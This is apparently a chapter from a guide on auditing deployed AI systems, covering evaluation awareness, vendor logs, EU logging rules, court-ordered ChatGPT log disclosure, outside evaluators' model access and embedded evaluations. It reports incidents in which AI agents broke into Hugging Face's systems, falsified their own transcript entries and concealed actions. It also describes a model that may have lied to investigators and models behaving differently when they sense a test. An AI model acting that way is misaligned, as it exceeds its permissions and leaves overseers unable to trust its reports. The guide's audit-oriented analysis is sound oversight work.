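A model may suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic has tried to measure how often this awareness affects what its models do, using tools that read their internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of the test transcripts it examined, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that this affects its confidence in the model's safety. It also instructs its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse,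 or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell whether to adjust the scores up or down.

OpenAI found that models behaved worse in some of its safety tests than in comparable real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its score substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose changed the score in the opposite direction. This may help explain why Fable 5.2 behaved better when peralice added the line about a benchmark, since that line also mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour.

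OpenAI has started tracking the gap between tests and real use. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats fixed tests as only one method, alongside monitoring models during training and use and auditing them adversarially.

Evaluation awareness probably matters little when a tester asks the housing chatbot for an income limit, because the answer depends mostly on the leaflet. It matters more when the tester is checking whether the chatbot would follow an instruction in its system prompt to mislead an applicant. Such a test should look like an ordinary conversation, with the spelling mistakes and missing details of real messages, and should go through the website applicants use.

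### What to ask for first

A requester who can get only a few things should start with the raw outputs, the test questions and the mark given to each output. The vendor must have had these to calculate its score, so supplying them requires no new test. If the vendor has not kept them, nobody can check the score, and the requester should give that score little weight.

A caseworker who has the outputs can re-mark the answers, count the referrals and check whether 300 questions are really 30 questions reworded. If there are too many outputs to read, the requester should choose a random sample instead of accepting examples from the vendor. If a caseworker re-marks 100 randomly chosen answers and agrees with every mark, the vendor probably marked no more than about 3 percent of the whole set wrongly.

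The next request should be for the right to add test cases, which a buyer can secure in the contract. The vendor's outputs don't show how the chatbot handles questions the vendor never asked. The union's members know which questions cause trouble, such as whether a grandmother living with the family counts towards household size. They should write down the correct answers before the test so nobody can adjust the marking afterwards.

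If the vendor objects that its questions are confidential or that the outputs contain applicants' personal data, it can show both under a confidentiality agreement, with names removed. Neither objection applies to new questions about invented applicants. The vendor can more reasonably limit the number of new questions, since each run costs money, but even 50 from experienced caseworkers could expose a fault that the vendor's own test missed.

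## Logs

A requester needs the logs to find out what a chatbot told real applicants, because an evaluation measures only how the chatbot answers questions that a tester has chosen.

### What an entry should contain

Suppose an applicant asks the housing chatbot on 3 March for the income limit for a household of three, and it gives her last year's figure. A log with only her question and the answer is enough to establish the mistake, but an investigator needs more fields to find the cause and identify who else got the same answer.

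| Field | What it should contain | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the applicant asked and when the chatbot answered | Vendor |
| Version | The exact model, system prompt, filters and settings | Vendor, though only the developer knows of unannounced changes to the model |
| Input | Her message, earlier messages and anything the software added | Vendor |
| Retrieved data | The leaflet, its date and the passage the software pasted in | Vendor; the office has the original leaflets |
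| Output | The model's answer, and what she saw after filtering | Vendor |
| Tool actions | Any search or booking the chatbot made, and the result | Vendor for the command, office for its effect |
| Human override | Who confirmed or changed a result, when and why | Office |

In this case the retrieved data would include a passage from last year's leaflet, and the investigator could search the log for every other answer that used it. The log entry has to include the passage itself because the office may since have replaced the leaflet with a new one of the same name.

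A log may not identify the version of the model that produced an answer. A vendor's software may request a model by a general name, and the developer can change the model behind that name. If the log records only the general name, it looks the same before and after the change. A better log records the most precise identifier the developer supplies with each answer, along with version numbers for the prompt and filters.

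If the chatbot can book appointments, the vendor's log may show only that the chatbot sent a booking request, while the office's calendar shows whether the appointment exists. Comparing the two is a useful check because a fault in one organisation's records is unlikely to appear in the other's. Both records need to use the same case number so that entries can be matched.

Human override matters most for tools that recommend decisions. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove human oversight. Better evidence includes the reviewer's name, what they had authority to decide, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. If caseworkers accepted all 5,000 of a tool's recommendations, the time they spent on each case would help show whether the tool was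 very accurate or they weren't checking.

Even a complete log entry doesn't show whether the applicant believed the answer, or whether she gave up on applying because of it.

### When nobody keeps the logs

Vendors have good reasons to delete logs. A housing office's logs can contain what people tell it about debts, illness and violence, and hackers cannot steal deleted records. The GDPR also forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

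Some developers offer business customers "zero data retention", meaning the developer does not store the customer's inputs and outputs after answering. A request to the developer for those conversations will fail, however strong the requester's legal rights are. But the vendor and the office can still keep their own copies, so a requester told that "no data is retained" should ask whose records that refers to.

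A procurement officer can use the contract to set how long logs are kept and who has access to them. Under one reasonable arrangement, the office keeps full entries until the appeal deadline passes, then deletes all but a small random sample with personal details removed. The office should hold the logs itself or have a right to export them. This also makes public-records requests more likely to succeed, as they did for officials' ChatGPT conversations in Washington State.

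A union that has no such contract should quickly send the employer a letter asking it to stop deleting logs. In the United States, an organisation that can reasonably expect a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, and the letter makes it harder for the employer to say later that it did not expect to be sued. The letter should also name the vendor's servers, where automatic deletion may otherwise continue.

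### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act will make logging compulsory for high-risk systems, such as tools that score job applicants. The main rule, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

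The article lists no fields for most systems, so a vendor could argue that its log need not include retrieved passages or the full output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database. Its logs must cover at least the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They need not include inputs that led to no match, so an auditor with only this minimum could not work out how often the system had failed to recognise someone.

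*Article 19* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) and *Article 26* (published by the European Commission) require vendors and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. An auditor who visits once a year may therefore find that half of the year's logs are gone.

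"Under its control" is another limit, because an employer whose vendor hosts the tool may control no logs. According to *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, an article on the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, the vendor must describe to the deployer how to collect, store and interpret the logs. That description is of little use if the vendor won't export the logs, so the employer still needs a contractual right to a copy.

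These duties, like the other high-risk rules, do not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a system already in use by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Vendors and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A scoring tool that a city buys in 2026 may therefore not be subject to the act's logging rules for more than three years.

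Only officials may demand the logs. National authorities can get them by sending the vendor a reasoned request. The European Commission's AI Office has this power for some systems, mainly those whose vendor also developed the underlying model. It can also appoint independent experts to help it, order a company to retain data, and impose daily penalties for ignoring a formal demand for information.

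Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documentation through the national authority that supervises AI systems. That authority must obtain it from the vendor or deployer where necessary. These requests can probably cover logs, although the amended article refers only to "information or documentation".

These rules give unions, journalists and applicants no right to logs. They can complain to the supervising authority, and a union that suspects discrimination could also take its evidence to an equality body. The authority or equality body might then obtain the logs, but wouldn't necessarily share them with the union. Applicants and workers can use the GDPR to get their own entries and then pool them, as Uber drivers did with their trip records.

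### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Courts can order much broader disclosure. The New York Times and other news organisations, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how it had used their articles in its answers. They first had to stop OpenAI from deleting the logs.

On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that the order also covered temporary chats and that District Judge Sidney Stein quickly rejected OpenAI's objections. Stein pointed out that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended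 that September.

According to OpenAI, the order did not apply to business customers with zero data retention. A court order to preserve logs cannot recover conversations that the company never stored.

The news organisations first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million, drawn from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang refused in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing information that identified users.

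OpenAI's *Memorandum of law* (2025) objected that the 20 million conversations were private and that, as the plaintiffs conceded, more than 99.99 percent had nothing to do with their claims. On that figure, fewer than 2,000 were relevant. The objection has some force, because people confide in ChatGPT and a detailed story can identify someone even without a name.

But OpenAI's alternative had a serious weakness, because if the company ran the search, the plaintiffs could not tell what it had missed, such as an answer that paraphrased an article without naming the newspaper. Wang also thought that conversations without any of the plaintiffs' text could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of their work was fair.

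Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), he found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" and thought she had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* confirms that OpenAI's search proposal and privacy argument both failed.

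Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20m ChatGPT logs* cites OpenAI as saying that the plaintiffs could search the logs but could not copy or print anything that wasn't directly relevant to the case. OpenAI also removed the personal details itself, so the plaintiffs had to rely on it not to remove anything they needed.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Later logs could greatly understate how much ChatGPT had reproduced such works before the filter.

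Parties to a lawsuit can obtain this kind of disclosure, but few unions or applicants could afford to fight for it as long as the news organisations suing OpenAI did. Other requesters can still cite the rulings when a vendor refuses all access on privacy grounds. The vendor can remove names, restrict copying and let the requester search the records on its premises. A housing office would have to take more care than OpenAI, because a caseworker might recognise an applicant from her story even without her name.

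### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI voluntarily gave outsiders access to another kind of log. The models were working as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, and OpenAI had a transcript of each agent's actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators could and could not examine. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

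The investigators agreed on the terms with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises but invited them back twice, so they spent six days there. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. Related activity had begun in training in May and continued after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either period.

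The investigators could answer seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to the incident. OpenAI had added the last question. The investigators were not to assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. Their findings are therefore good evidence about one week but can't show how often OpenAI's agents behave this way.

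Other requesters can learn most from how the investigators discovered that their data was incomplete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators had a separate record of messages the agents had sent one another. They picked 100 of these messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

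OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these, so the total came to about 1,300. In a new random sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more only to an agent. Without the separate record of messages, they would have struggled to tell how much was missing from the first set of transcripts.

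Many transcripts were missing short stretches, and the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. These estimates are usually accurate to within a minute, but a few may be hours off. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out better forgeries.

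The investigators also couldn't query the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't repeat a task with different instructions to see what had caused the behaviour. By contrast, the reporters who obtained Rotterdam's welfare model could change one fact about a person and run the model again.

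OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They negotiated the right to tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important without an agreed explanation, and stated that it had not done so. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

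The investigators took no fee, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself run about 5 percent of the agents in the incident.

GPT-5.6 Sol left a large amount of data out of an early chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and sometimes described an agent's deception too kindly. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to trust much of its work, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. It would have been useful to have another company's model reread a random sample of the transcripts, though OpenAI might not have agreed to share them with a competitor.

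The investigators established much more than anyone could have from OpenAI's own account, because they read original records and tested whether they were complete. But OpenAI decided what they could investigate and publish, and a union or a city could not have demanded the same access.

### Drawing a sample that means something

The requester should draw conversations at random from a complete index to estimate how often the chatbot is wrong. A vendor that chooses which conversations to show can leave out the bad ones, while a union that collects complaints misses satisfied applicants, who don't complain.

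The index lists every conversation in a given period by number, time, version and language, without the text. The vendor should finalize the index before the requester draws any numbers, so that the vendor cannot later remove an awkward entry unnoticed. The requester should then select conversations with a random-number generator, so that the vendor cannot accuse the requester of picking the worst cases. Drawing whole conversations is best, because an applicant may mention a relevant detail, such as her mother, only in a later message.

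Suppose the index for March lists 40,000 conversations. The union draws 400, and caseworkers find that the chatbot gave wrong information in 12 of them, or 3 percent. The true rate is probably between about 1.6 and 5.2 percent, or roughly 650 to 2,100 conversations that month. If the index lists each conversation's language, the union can also sample Somali conversations separately.

Missing records matter as much as missing data did in New York's bias audits. Suppose the vendor cannot produce 40 of the 400 conversations, and the caseworkers find the same 12 errors in the other 360. The error rate in the sample could be from 3 percent, if none of the missing conversations had an error, to 13 percent, if they all did. The union should report both figures and ask why the records are missing.

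The index itself may be incomplete. The union can compare its total with the number of conversations on the vendor's invoices or with visits to the office's website. If the chatbot is public, the union can also run a simple test like the one at OpenAI. It holds 100 conversations with the chatbot on different days, saves the answers, and later looks for the conversations in the index. If all 100 are there, the vendor has probably omitted no more than about 3 percent of conversations, by the same bound that applies to a clean evaluation. The union can also compare the saved answers with the logged ones to check whether anyone has altered the logs.

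The office should remove personal data after drawing the sample, so that nobody has to edit all 40,000 conversations. It can replace each name with a label, such as "Applicant 1" or "Daughter", and remove addresses and case numbers. It should keep household size, ages and income where possible, because a caseworker needs them to judge whether the answer was right. If those details could identify someone, the caseworker can read that conversation at the office without taking a copy.

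To make later changes to the logs detectable, the vendor can use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always produces the same code, but changing even a comma produces a different one. If the calculation for each log entry includes the previous entry's code, changing one entry also changes every code after it. The vendor can send the last code of each day to the auditor or the union without revealing anything about the conversations. If someone later changes an old entry, the recalculated codes will no longer match the ones the vendor sent.

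A seal cannot show that an entry was true when the vendor made it. It also won't match a copy from which the office has removed names, because removing them changes the code. An auditor with access to the originals should therefore check their codes first and then compare the originals with the edited copies.

A system that can run commands should have no way to write to its own log. The technology company noze recommends in *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* that organisations store such records where the system they are observing cannot reach them. The falsified entries at OpenAI are a good reason to do so. The advice is less urgent for a chatbot that can only answer questions, where the main risk is that a person edits or deletes the records.

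This is a manageable amount of work for the housing office. At three minutes each, a caseworker could read and mark 400 conversations in twenty hours, without needing an AI model.

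## Outside evaluators' access to models and weights

Logs and test answers show what a chatbot told people, but they often can't show why it gave an answer or what the model behind it would do in other conditions. To find out, evaluators ask the developer for deeper access, up to a copy of the weights. Developers usually give less than that, partly because deep access makes it easier to steal a model.

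### Degrees of access

Outside evaluators can use ordinary queries to measure how often the model states the wrong income limit when it has the right leaflet. A model card won't include that error rate.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers tend to hide the raw text or show users only a summary. An evaluator who can read the full reasoning can often tell why the chatbot sent an applicant to the phone line instead of giving her the limit. The applicant sees the same reply whether the model found no figure for a household of three in the leaflet or found the figure and followed an instruction not to give it. The reasoning can still mislead, since a model may not mention everything that influenced its answer.

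A developer can also let evaluators use a version of the model that it hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, and turn off the filters around it. Evaluators can then test what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. If the ordinary version refuses to help with a cyberattack, its reasoning doesn't show how good its help would have been. The housing office would benefit mainly from having the filters turned off. If the reply to the applicant fleeing an abusive partner stops partway, the evaluator can ask again without the filter and see whether the model had a good answer for her.

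Fine-tuning means training a model further on a fairly small set of examples. Evaluators can use it to test whether a model's good behaviour would last through more training. Suppose the vendor plans to train the model on ten years of the office's letters, in which staff were curter with foreign applicants. The evaluator could train a copy on a sample of those letters and check whether the copy becomes curter with foreign applicants too. Charnock and colleagues add that fine-tuning can reveal dangerous abilities that prompting alone does not, so it gives a better estimate of the most a model can do.

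Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing an input. They can help an evaluator judge whether the model treats a question as a test, even when its output doesn't say so. Researchers record activations in cases where they already know the answer, then train a small program, called a probe, to classify new cases from their activations. Probes make mistakes, so their results are more useful as leads to investigate than as proof.

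Log-probabilities give a more limited view of the model's workings. They show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word, which could save a lot of work in the test that swaps "Anna" for "Amina". If the model answers yes or no without reasoning first, the evaluator can run each version once and read the probability of "yes", instead of running both many times.

An evaluator with a copy of the weights can run all of these tests without the developer's help, except those that involve the developer's filters. The copy also lets other people check later whether a result still holds for the same model. Access through the developer's servers ends when the developer withdraws the model, as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident found. The reporters who had Rotterdam's model file could run it as often as they liked.

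### Proposals for controlled access

Structured access lets outsiders study a model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy. It gives them more than plain queries would, but less than the weights. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. They found that lack of access often limited research, but needs varied greatly between fields. They recommended that developers build a special interface for researchers to give outsiders the minimum access their work requires.

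According to Hurel and colleagues, Casper and others argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send queries can try a limited number of inputs, may bias the result by their choice of inputs, and may misjudge what caused an answer. They thought rigorous auditors could need to see the model's internals and have information about its training.

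The argument for letting evaluators look inside a model is strongest when someone has deliberately hidden a behaviour. Suppose a scoring model contains a backdoor that makes it approve any application with a certain reference number. Testers could submit a million ordinary applications without ever using that number, and so fail to detect the backdoor. Looking inside the model would improve their chances of finding it but wouldn't guarantee that they would.

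The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign its safety chapter to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't spell out what that is. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to fill the gap:

- Access Level 1 (AL1) includes queries, raw reasoning, a version without safeguards, the system prompt and at least 20 working days.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed description of the developer's own tests.
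- AL3 adds a full view of activations, the developer's complete test reports and more than 20 working days.

The paper treats AL1 as the minimum under the code and proposes it for minor updates or models that pose little risk. It suggests that leading companies could already offer AL2. In practice, outside evaluators have often been given less than even the lowest level. For example, those who evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

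Hurel and colleagues treated evaluators' access as a security problem. With Google's support, they consulted 39 experts and matched kinds of access with risks such as theft, stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends. They recommend protections such as giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. They warn that even plain queries carry some risk. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated queries to reproduce its models' abilities.

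Hurel and colleagues borrowed the names of their access levels from Charnock and colleagues, but the two papers place some items differently.

| What the evaluator gets | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | AL1 | AL2 |
| System prompt | AL1 | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning | AL2 | AL2 |
| Full view of activations | AL3 | AL3 |
| Weights | Not listed at any level | AL3 |

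A contract that promises "AL1 access" could therefore leave out the reasoning and the system prompt, so it should list the items to be provided instead of naming a level. On weights, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to study everything inside the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers, whereas Hurel and colleagues include full access to the weights in the highest level.

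Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level for leading developers in general. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet.

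On this scale, an auditor could have a model's weights and still provide little assurance about the company, because the auditor can't tell from the weights what other models the company runs internally or whether its staff follow its safety rules. Brundage and colleagues make a good case for judging the whole company, though several of them work for organisations that do such assessments and would gain from wider use of audits.

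Bucknall and Trager's principle of matching access to the question is the most useful one for questions about a deployed system. A union that wants to know how often a chatbot misleads Somali speakers needs to query the product its members' clients use. Full access to the model's activations would cost far more to arrange and would not answer that question.

### METR's pilot with four developers

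Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR tried out deeper access by assessing AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving.

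METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust. METR could not have examined this by testing the companies' public products.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed companies' approval to publish.

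Until a company approved the release of any of its information, it could leave the pilot for any reason without METR telling the public. Readers of the report therefore can't tell whether another company joined and withdrew. A company with bad results would have had the strongest reason to leave, so a series of reports on these terms could make the industry look safer than it is.

Companies could also have their information removed or made anonymous. METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says the companies removed a number of interesting details.

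METR acknowledges that the arrangement affected its judgement. Because its work depends on good relations with the companies, it offered them the silent exit and objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

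Leaving out a claim that is both weak and beside the point is good editing. Avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss for buyers, who have to choose between those companies' models. According to METR's website, companies in its pilots have also given it model access and tokens (the units in which developers meter use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator can accept such help and remain honest, but it would lose that help if the company ended the relationship.

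Evaluators also depend on employees who can talk to them. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026, had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. He says in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. OpenAI says the three broke its policies on sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not link the dismissals to contact with METR.

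### Evaluators inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, evaluators argued that they needed to work inside AI companies. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Its post *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose long before outside testers would have received a finished model. Another of its posts, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), records that leading developers committed in September to giving outsiders "employee-like" access to training, evaluation and deployment.

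OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

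Goodfire will analyse the models' internals. In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had used this kind of access to study a closed model. Goodfire plans to publish findings, but it will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work closer to consulting than to an audit.

Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are better in some respects than those of METR's pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo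 can say so. These terms are a useful model for other contracts because they at least let the evaluator tell readers where evidence is missing.

Critics think the access falls well short of the promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work, assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

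By early December, OpenAI and Apollo disagreed about the scope they had agreed for the pilot. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The public learned of the dispute while the pilot was still under way, which the silent exit in METR's pilot would have made less likely. But Apollo has no regulator or court order to support it, so it can do little about a narrow scope except complain or leave.

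### Whether weights are worth the risk

A developer cannot take back stolen weights. The thief can run the model indefinitely, remove its safeguards by further training and pass it on. In February 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA to researchers it had approved, and the weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta published the weights of several later models, so the leak may have done the company little harm. A leak would do much more harm to a developer whose business depends on keeping its model closed, and it might also do more harm to the public if the model could help people carry out serious cyberattacks.

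Charnock and colleagues consider such leaks unlikely and think companies can reduce the risk with methods that other industries already use. Evaluators can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, with escorts, temporary accounts and a ban on connecting their own devices to wireless networks. They can also inspect activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The interface needs protection too, because someone who sees enough of a model's internal numbers may be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

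A secure room removes much of the risk of theft, but it gives the evaluator less control than having a copy of the model. The developer decides when the evaluator can enter, may be able to see which tests the evaluator runs, and can withdraw the model afterwards. A contract can limit withdrawal by requiring the developer to keep the tested version available for a fixed period, such as a year, in case someone disputes the results.

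Inspecting weights can be worthwhile when a government needs to know whether a model contains a backdoor or is hiding an ability. It helps very little with most questions about a deployed system, because the weights don't include the documents or filters the system uses. An ordinary buyer therefore loses almost nothing by following M-26-04's advice against demanding weights.

### Models with public weights

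If the vendor uses an open-weight model, an evaluator can download it and run every kind of test in this section except those that involve the vendor's own filters. Nobody has to approve the work, and others can repeat it. Research on open-weight models has produced much of the evidence that looking inside a model reveals behaviour that queries miss.

Model size is one obstacle. Each weight typically takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good graphics card. A model with 70 billion needs about 140 gigabytes. To run it, a union would have to rent specialised machines, which it could do by the hour.

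The vendor may also have fine-tuned the public model on its own data, in which case tests of the downloaded version apply only to the model the vendor started from. The requester should ask whether the vendor has trained the model further and on what data. A vendor that has done so will have its own weights, which it may guard as closely as any developer does.

### What regulators can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office compel developers to give it access to general-purpose models, which voluntary evaluators cannot do. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer has complied with the law. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the panel of independent scientists that advises it. The developer must then provide access through an interface or "further appropriate technical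 means and tools, including source code", and risks a fine if it refuses.

The article doesn't mention weights. The office could argue that "further appropriate technical means" includes them, and a developer would probably reply that a secure interface is enough. That reply would be reasonable for most investigations, because the interface could expose the model's activations without letting anyone copy the model.

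The office can appoint independent experts to do the work, and it will probably need to because its evaluation unit is so small. METR already gives it technical assistance. METR offered companies the option to withdraw quietly, but a developer can't withdraw from a legal investigation that uses appointed experts. However, officials and their experts must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn only the conclusion.

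Once the postponed rules take effect, national authorities will be able to see the documentation for high-risk systems and the data used to develop them. They will be able to demand the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and tests and documents haven't settled the question. An equality body that can't tell from the documents whether a system discriminates can ask the supervising authority to organise a technical test. A union with evidence of discrimination could ask the equality body to request such a test, which would probably help its members more than a copy of the weights.

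The United States has no comparable general power. Hurel and colleagues note that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements.

### Appointing an evaluator

A union or an ordinary buyer will rarely get the weights of a closed model. The developer has no reason to risk sharing them with one customer, and few unions could study them anyway. A more realistic plan is to appoint an evaluator to test the deployed system, and to rely on published assessments of the underlying model.

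The organisations working inside OpenAI focus on risks such as models that subvert their developers' controls, so they may have little interest in a housing chatbot. A university team or a software-testing firm, working with an experienced caseworker, would be a better choice. The union should ask candidates whether they receive money, free model use or other work from the vendor or developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing such ties and requiring a waiting period before people move between an AI company and an audit role.

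The buyer can secure the evaluator's access in its contract with the vendor. A union without a contract can ask the employer to do this, or propose the kind of secrecy agreement that Detroit Edison offered for its aptitude test. Either way, the agreement should cover the following points:

- the question, such as whether Spanish speakers get wrong income limits more often than English speakers
- the product exactly as users receive it, plus the system prompt, the leaflets, a sample of the logs and a copy with the filters turned off
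- at least 20 working days, with the same version available throughout
- a promise that the vendor will not close the evaluator's account or sue over tests within the agreed scope
- the right to publish the conclusions, with redactions only for listed kinds of confidential information
- the right to say publicly that the vendor refused access, removed evidence or ended the work early

Vendors will probably resist the last point most. Without it, a vendor could cooperate until the results looked bad and then withdraw, and nobody outside would know.

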